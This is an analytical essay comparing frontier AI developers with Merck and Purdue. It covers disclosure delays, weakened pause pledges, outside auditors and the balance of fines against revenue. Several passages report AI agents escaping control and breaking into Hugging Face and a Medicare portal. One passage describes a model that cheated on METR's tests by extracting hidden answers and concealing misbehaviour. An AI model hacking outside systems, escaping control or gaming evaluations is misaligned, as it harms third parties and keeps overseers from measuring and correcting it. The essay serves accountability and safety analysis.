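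OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that if a rival has already released a dangerous system, the world is more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's safeguards can prevent less of the harm. Under the framework, an internal group of safety advisers makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the decisions and the board oversees them.

This reasoning works fairly well for deliberate misuse. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, another company prevents few attacks by refusing the same request. It works less well for accidents, because if a developer loses control of its own model, the resulting harm adds to any harm its rivals' models have caused.

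Safeguards could also decline gradually under the requirement to stay more protective than the rival. Suppose two companies follow such a clause and their safeguards score 10 and 8. If a third company releases a system whose safeguards score 3, the first two could drop to 5 and 4 and still be more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

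### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded by former OpenAI staff and presents itself as especially concerned with safety. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

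Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Version 3.4, issued in July, kept the appendix.

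The company openly gave competition as a reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reports that it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns.

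The argument has some force, because a careful company that stops may lose customers, researchers and influence over the rules, and someone else may build the dangerous system anyway. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, when it already had strong competitors. A promise to pause means little unless the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. The argument is also very convenient for Anthropic, because it justifies the course that earns more money, and any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can use it.

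Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Many of them now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic did announce the change instead of quietly ignoring the old rule, so critics knew about it from the first day.

### Three delays in disclosing AI incidents

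In 2026 several companies found that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers on their own, had entered outside systems without permission during training or tests. In the best-known case, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

The dates are clearest for an incident in Australia, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from nearly 100 pages of messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. On 18 June in the United States (19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had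 accessed patient records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. It therefore took up to eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it.

OpenAI attributed the last four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Sorting real intrusions from harmless activity in so many records must have taken time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its system within five days of the email, and could have repaired it in August if OpenAI had told the agency then.

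OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia didn't see it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government was responsible for part of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the method of notification unacceptable. OpenAI later admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

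Google and Anthropic had incidents too. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. Google confirmed this only in September, after a press report. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's incidents began in April, although the Ukrainian report describes Google's as the first known case of its kind.

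| Incident | When it happened | First disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | To the agency affected, 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Google, cybersecurity test | May 2026 | To the public, September, after a press report | 3 to 5 months |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | From April 2026 | To the public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

The table isn't enough to rank the companies, because telling a victim privately is different from telling the public, and a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Google's case looks worst on the dates because Google confirmed a press report instead of volunteering the information, but that case also has the least public evidence.

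None of these dates shows that anyone delayed for commercial reasons. But the companies could have lost a lot of business, since customers will hesitate to give an agent access to their systems if it has broken into someone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing on price. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

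Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. OpenAI published a new disclosure policy on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. In it, the company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

### California's lawsuit and the outside assessors

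On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the first state lawsuit over these attacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, while telling the public that it kept them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that its agents had already escaped. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

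The complaint also states that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The number is hard to interpret without those details, because the incidents could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one attacking a company.

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI developer has found. The company pointed out that it had published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, paid for an independent one and notified the organizations affected. It had also called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These disclosures count in OpenAI's favour,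 but they don't answer the allegation that it missed earlier signs.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its safety work from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

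Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* includes Apollo's explanation of the terms that govern what it can disclose. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

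This gives OpenAI some control over what the public learns, but does not let it secretly suppress a bad result. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements still fall short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

### Pauses and a shelved model

Companies also made several decisions in 2026 that probably cost them money. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some training of its most advanced models after the Hugging Face attack and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

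On 25 September, OpenAI paused for a second time, suspending training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites, while other reports point to a model that had gained limited internet access during training a few days earlier. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

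This second pause lasted six days, and OpenAI kept selling all its existing products throughout. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that four days into the pause, OpenAI released another model, which the company itself rated in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. A pause in training delays future products, so at first it costs much less than withdrawing a current one.

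OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do. OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new model.

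Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training for a new model by more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company did this to protect the model better against theft. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals.

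(The same article says the prospectus revealed incidents that Anthropic had not disclosed before, in which four models reached outside systems. That can't be right about the breaches Anthropic had announced in July, although the prospectus may have added details, such as how long the sessions lasted.)

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This may be partly the same delay as the one in the prospectus. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied a safety incident had caused the postponement and said Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research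 projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

| Decision | Company's stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Strengthen safety after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, September | Need for additional safeguards | Six days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet safety criteria | Successor released by 17 November |
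| Anthropic delays the first stage of training | Protection against theft, stronger safeguards | At least six weeks |

These decisions are evidence against the view that the companies will never give up revenue for safety. Anthropic's delay is also hard to reconcile with its argument in February that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Its critics had expected it to do nothing that would interfere much with its business, and the six-week delay went slightly beyond what they expected.

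But the companies also had commercial reasons for these decisions. Anyone who steals a model can use what Anthropic paid billions to build, so protecting it is good business. A model that exceeds its permissions could damage customers' systems and bring lawsuits. OpenAI paused only after its agents had caused public incidents, when continuing would have been embarrassing. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counted.

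### How much money was at stake

Outsiders know more about Anthropic's finances than OpenAI's because of Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI planned to delay its listing until 2027, so it did not yet have to publish accounts. The figures for Anthropic come from the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* and, for the third quarter, from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

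| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Usual for annual figures in a prospectus |
| 2024 | $386 million | Usual for annual figures in a prospectus |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Usual for annual figures in a prospectus |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Treat as unaudited |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Unaudited |

Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, a figure reported in headlines such as the one on Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The net loss is misleading as a measure of the business because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic's rising value had increased what it owed to certain investors on paper (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

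Anthropic depends unusually heavily on new models. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of its sales, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026.

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters. If a six-week delay pushed all such growth back by six weeks, quarterly revenue would be roughly 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.7 billion on a quarter the size of the third. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models in the meantime. It could be larger if customers switched to a rival and stayed there.

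Anthropic could afford such a loss. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand in October, and its listing on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion. Amodei announced the longer delay 11 days later. Investors had some warning, since the prospectus had mentioned a delay and said that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. But the price of their shares depends heavily on growth, which may make the next delay harder to justify to them.

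Outside shareholders won't be able to forbid a pause. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees can overrule the trust. If he is right, future decisions to pause will depend mainly on people who own a great deal of Anthropic's stock.

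## Which patterns carry over to AI developers and which do not

Six patterns appear in the Merck and Purdue cases. The table compares each with the closest public evidence about frontier AI developers. "Strong" means AI developers are in much the same position or have acted in much the same way. "Partial" means only some of the pattern fits, and "absent" means there is no clear public example.

| Pattern | Merck and Purdue | Closest AI evidence | Match |
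|---|---|---|---|
| The seller alone holds the data | Merck kept the Alzheimer's trial deaths from ethics committees, and Purdue never published its review of withdrawal symptoms | Outside testers see mostly what developers choose to show them | Strong |
| A convenient explanation is adopted untested | Merck told the public that naproxen had prevented heart attacks | Developers argue that pausing alone would make the world less safe | Partial |
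| The counting rule is chosen after the result is known | With the deaths already in hand, Merck sent the FDA a mixture of counting periods that narrowed the gap | One model's score varies 24-fold with the rule, but an independent tester published every version | Absent |
| Harm must be proved before anyone acts | Merck called the extra deaths "most consistent with chance fluctuations" | Developers add safeguards against some dangers they can't rule out, but not against all | Partial |
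| Reassuring wording outruns the evidence | Merck claimed a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" after VIGOR | OpenAI published mental health figures that couldn't show any improvement | Partial |
| Pay and penalties favour selling | Purdue's sales staff earned more from bonuses than from salary, and its 2007 payment was under a quarter of its revenue from the drug | Founders hold valuable stock, and European fines stop at 3% of a year's revenue | Strong |

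AI developers' circumstances strongly match those of Merck and Purdue in two ways. They control the safety evidence, and they stand to gain far more from sales than they could lose in fines. There is less evidence that they have behaved like those companies, though no court has yet opened their files.

### Who holds the data

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. An assessor with only these sources can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers grant deeper access through private contracts, but they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Brundage and his co-authors propose four levels of audit. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the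 highest level, and nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two.

Developers have also withheld information that outsiders expected. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised for such models at a White House meeting in 2023. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the Financial Times found that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, and that Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on the cause.

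Outsiders can test AI models more easily than they could test Vioxx. Anyone can test a released model for a modest sum, whereas repeating VIGOR would have taken 8,000 patients. But these tests don't cover models still in training, which were behind some of the break-ins of 2026, or harms that show up only in millions of private conversations. Also, no American agency holds files on AI models like the FDA's files on Vioxx.

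### Explanations that suit the company

Merck's naproxen explanation was a claim about why something had already happened, and a placebo-controlled trial could have tested it. The AI companies' argument that a careful company makes the world less safe by stopping is a forecast about what its rivals would do, which is just as convenient and even harder to test. But unlike Merck's explanation, which implied that there was no danger, this argument assumes that the danger is real.

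A better comparison may be how METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, interpreted faults in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported in June that the model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. It found this partly reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch such obvious faults and was willing to share them, the company would probably also catch worse ones, such as a model systematically seeking power.

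That explanation is convenient for OpenAI, and nobody has tested it. But METR described what would undermine it. If future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection, and METR said checking this would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. Merck could have done something similar in 2000 by saying which results would count against its naproxen explanation.

### One model, three scores

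METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 software tasks and measuring each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

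Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves six honestly, fails six honestly and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and tasks of this length are beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and they are well within it. If the tester excludes the eight cheating attempts, the rate is 6 out of 12, or exactly 50%.

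These are METR's actual results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. By comparison, the relative risk of death in Merck's Alzheimer's trials ranged only from 1.72 to 2.86 across the different ways of counting deaths. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks.

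None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

A company choosing among these numbers would be tempted by both high and low ones. A horizon of 270 hours would impress customers, but it would also suggest that the model might be able to automate AI research, which OpenAI's safety framework treats as a critical danger. METR considered none of the figures robust, but still concluded that the model was below the critical level, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

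METR's handling of the results was the opposite of Merck's, because METR is independent of OpenAI, already had a standard rule, and published all three results. But its independence has limits, since OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

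Among AI developers, the closest parallel to a suspicious choice of evidence concerns performance rather than safety. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites reports that Meta may have entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking instead of the version it released. A developer could also choose a favourable counting rule in its own safety tests, and outsiders would probably never find out.

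### The burden of proof

Merck dismissed the excess deaths as chance a month after its own staff circulated a p-value of 0.001. Frontier AI developers sometimes take precautions before a risk is established. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons, though it had not established that the model could. Under that standard, Merck would have had to warn doctors in 2001 unless it could show that Vioxx was not causing the deaths.

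This is a real difference, but Anthropic still sold the model, and it is easier to take a precaution that doesn't prevent a sale. Safety frameworks also deal mainly with catastrophes. In April 2025, OpenAI took no such precaution with a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though its testers were uneasy about it.

The demand for proof is more common in arguments about regulation. Casper and his co-authors quote California governor Gavin Newsom, who said when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. They also quote the investor Martin Casado, who argued for keeping existing rules until people understand how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Casado has a point, because new rules have drawbacks too. But if companies hold most of the evidence and no law makes them produce it, proof could take a very long time to arrive.

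### Reassuring words

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis. DT Next's *Moral hazard* objects that the company left out earlier rates, so readers couldn't tell whether its safeguards had improved anything. Publishing the figures was still better than what Merck did with its Cardiovascular Card, which left out the only trial doctors were asking about.

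A company's reassurances can also go further than its evidence supports when it tests a product on one group and sells it to another. Merck's trials left out many of the patients most likely to have a heart attack. Similarly, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that AI developers test their systems as if every user were a typical adult, then release them to children, distressed teenagers and old people with failing memories. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* also finds that people often apply AI safety results well beyond the conditions tested.

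The bluntest accusation comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in September 2026 that the industry had for too long deceived people by hiding that its technology has risks, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's *Глава Anthropic*. He gave no details, and he benefits if people see Anthropic as the honest exception. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled dangerous models is more specific, but the state hasn't yet proved it.

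### Penalties against revenue

Purdue's payment in 2007 was small compared with what it had earned from the drug, and Merck's payment in 2011 was smaller still. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower ceiling for companies that make general-purpose models, which can be fined up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Penalty | Compared with | Share |
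|---|---|---|
| Purdue, 2007: $634.5 million | $2.8 billion from OxyContin, January 1996 to June 2001 | 23% |
| Merck, 2011: $950 million | At least $6.5 billion from Vioxx in 1999 to 2001 and in 2003 | Under 15% |
| European Union ceiling for general-purpose AI | One year's worldwide revenue | 3% |

(Merck's true share is lower, because the table leaves out sales in 2002 and 2004. All three rows use revenue, and a penalty takes a larger share of profit.)

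Because the 3% cap is based on the previous year's revenue, the maximum fine for a fast-growing company is less than 3% of its current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a single fine in 2026 could have been at most about $138 million. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in that much every 18 hours. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes the general point that rich technology companies can treat fines as "a budget line".

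Fines are only part of what a company can lose. Merck's total bill for Vioxx, including lawsuits and legal fees, was about nine times what it paid the government in 2011. AI developers may face similar costs. Stan (2026) notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have refused to give chatbots the legal protection that websites have for what their users post. In November, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a lawsuit to stop five developers from building advanced systems. The European Commission can also demand that a company withdraw a model, which could hurt Anthropic far more than a fine because Anthropic depends so heavily on new models.

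There is less evidence on pay. Nothing public shows that an AI developer rewards its staff for sales as directly as Purdue did, though Anthropic's founders hold stock that gains value as the company grows.

### Where AI is unlike a drug

Researchers could measure the harm from Vioxx because heart attacks are easy to define and a placebo group showed how many to expect. There is no agreed list of injuries caused by AI. Williams and Scurrell cite the Stanford AI Index, which counted 149 harmful incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These figures have the same weakness as case reports about drugs, and use of AI grew enormously over the same period, so we can't tell from the rise whether AI became more dangerous per user. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues still recommend a formal reporting system like those used in medicine, because many problems appear only after release. Like drug reporting,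 such a system would probably miss a small rise in something common, such as depression.

Developers could get better evidence from tests they already run. They try new versions on some users and compare the results, so they could also check whether one version leaves people lonelier or more dependent. This would compare two versions of a chatbot rather than a chatbot with no chatbot, but VIGOR also compared two drugs and still revealed a great deal.

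Drugs also need approval before sale, and in most places AI models don't. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that no federal law required safety testing of commercial AI. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that encouraged but did not require companies to share models with the government, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares the situation to drug sales before 1938. In 1937, a new liquid medicine killed more than 100 people after the American company that made it checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. Congress required evidence of safety the next year.

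Another difference from Vioxx is that AI can harm people who don't use it. Vioxx harmed the people who took it, so a clear warning could have helped them decide whether to take it. A warning to customers would not have protected Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked even though it had no part in their tests. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026) describes a man who exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before he shot nine people at Florida State University, killing two. It is hard to know what he would have done without the chatbot, but his victims had no control over how he used it. OxyContin is a closer precedent than Vioxx because it also killed people who had never been patients.

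AI companies can also reverse a mistake much faster than drug companies can. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update after three days, while Vioxx stayed on sale for more than four years after VIGOR. This applies only to models that run on the company's own computers. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, or undo a break-in. The fast pace of AI development also makes careful testing harder. APPROVe was designed to follow each patient for three years, and most AI models would be obsolete by then. Brundage and his co-authors warn that an audit can become misleading within weeks.

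### Warnings as honesty and as advertising

Merck and Purdue played down the dangers of their products, while the heads of AI companies say that theirs might cause a catastrophe. Critics see these warnings as another way to sell. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) argues that talk of world-ending power flatters the companies and attracts investors. It notes that Sam Altman warned electricity companies about AI attacks on the grid while offering them OpenAI's products.

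Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks AI executives warn of future disasters to distract from discrimination and deepfakes, which look minor by comparison. Tobacco companies, he says, asked for more research into present harm instead. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute likewise says that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to the harm its current products do.

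The other reading is that the warnings are sincere. Amodei told CBS News that his concerns were genuine. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that in June 2026 he called for compulsory outside testing and for a government power to stop the release of dangerous models. Those proposals go further than a publicity campaign would seem to require. Some employees have also acted on their fears. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and denied that warnings like his were a marketing stunt.

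Amodei's proposal doesn't settle the matter, because strict rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* objects that under Anthropic's draft bill, regulators would step in only if a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The article treats this as permission to kill 50 people, which is unfair, since ordinary liability law would still apply to smaller harms. But the thresholds do exclude most of the harms at issue in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

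Both readings are probably true of some people, and one person can sincerely fear AI and also notice that saying so helps raise money. Either way, a general warning is a poor substitute for disclosure. Customers can't learn from it what went wrong with the model on sale today, and it is much less damaging to the company than admitting a particular failure. Anthropic's July announcement that its models had breached three organizations is therefore better evidence of honesty than speeches about extinction.

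### Arguments over the drug and tobacco comparisons

Casper and his co-authors think AI companies may be doing what industries did in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, when they funded biased research and insisted that nobody knew enough to act. To show the resemblance, they ask readers to guess the subjects of three unlabelled quotations, which come from 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper on climate change and a 2024 letter opposing the Californian AI bill. They also report that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to industry that the article didn't disclose.

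The criticism of undisclosed ties is fair, and the ties recall the review articles on Vioxx that didn't mention Merck's money. The guessing game proves less, because anyone who sincerely thinks the evidence is weak will sound like a tobacco lobbyist pretending to think so. Casper and his co-authors accept that people who call for more evidence are a varied group with different motives.

Guest (2026) goes further in *We've been here before!*, arguing that there is good reason to think AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did. She may be right about some of them, but prosecutors needed several years and hundreds of subpoenas to prove something similar at Purdue.

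Hiscott uses the tobacco comparison mainly to argue against waiting for proof. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Like Casper and his co-authors, she wants rules that make companies register their models and record and report the risks they find. Such rules would produce evidence without restricting in advance what anyone may build, so they should appeal even to people who doubt the dangers.

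Other writers reject the comparison or the conclusions drawn from it. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call an FDA for algorithms a "regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Casper and his co-authors quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the drug cases to draw conclusions about the risk of extinction from AI. It matters less for ordinary harms such as break-ins and dependence on chatbots, because these have already happened.

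The AI Now Institute is wary of the phrase "an FDA for AI". It thinks drug-style testing suits particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease, better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything those models might do. It sees the FDA's main achievement as forcing companies to produce evidence that would otherwise not exist.

Vioxx and OxyContin support that view of what to copy. The FDA approved both drugs, so requiring approval before sale was not enough to prevent either disaster. The agency had too little power after approval. Painkillers are also a better comparison for AI than cigarettes, because they do a lot of good, and a regulator that is too strict with them leaves people in pain.

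### How often money distorts the evidence

Merck and Purdue are famous because things went badly wrong. Companies that notice a safety signal, investigate it and change the label get much less attention. The two scandals can therefore show how revenue distorts judgement, but not how often it does. Adding more scandals doesn't solve this problem. Fontanarosa (2004), writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, says that the published report of Celebrex's large stomach trial used six months of data when there were 12. That shows Merck wasn't alone, but people noticed this case too because something was wrong.

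Systematic reviews are better evidence because they don't start from disasters. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for the Cochrane research network, combined papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device companies with other studies. It included 75 papers, which together covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies:

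| Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

The first ratio implies that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of 100 company studies would. Company studies were no worse on the usual measures of quality, and better at concealing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from something the standard checks miss. For example, a company might compare its product with a weak alternative. A more innocent possibility is that companies pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed.

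The review's evidence is weakest on harms, which matter most here. Only four papers compared results on harms, the reviewers rated that evidence as very low quality, and the interval ranges from a large bias in favour of the sponsor to a moderate one against it. The finding about conclusions is more relevant. The conclusions of company studies were less likely to match their own data, and several of the articles on Vioxx had the same problem.

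A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, covered 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are more likely to have favourable results, so both figures are probably higher than for trials in general.

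Nobody has done a comparable review of AI safety tests. Such a review would need many cases in which a developer and an independent group tested the same model for the same danger. Independent groups are also hard to find. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of leading universities, in which 88% of the AI faculty had at some point received money from big technology companies or worked for them.
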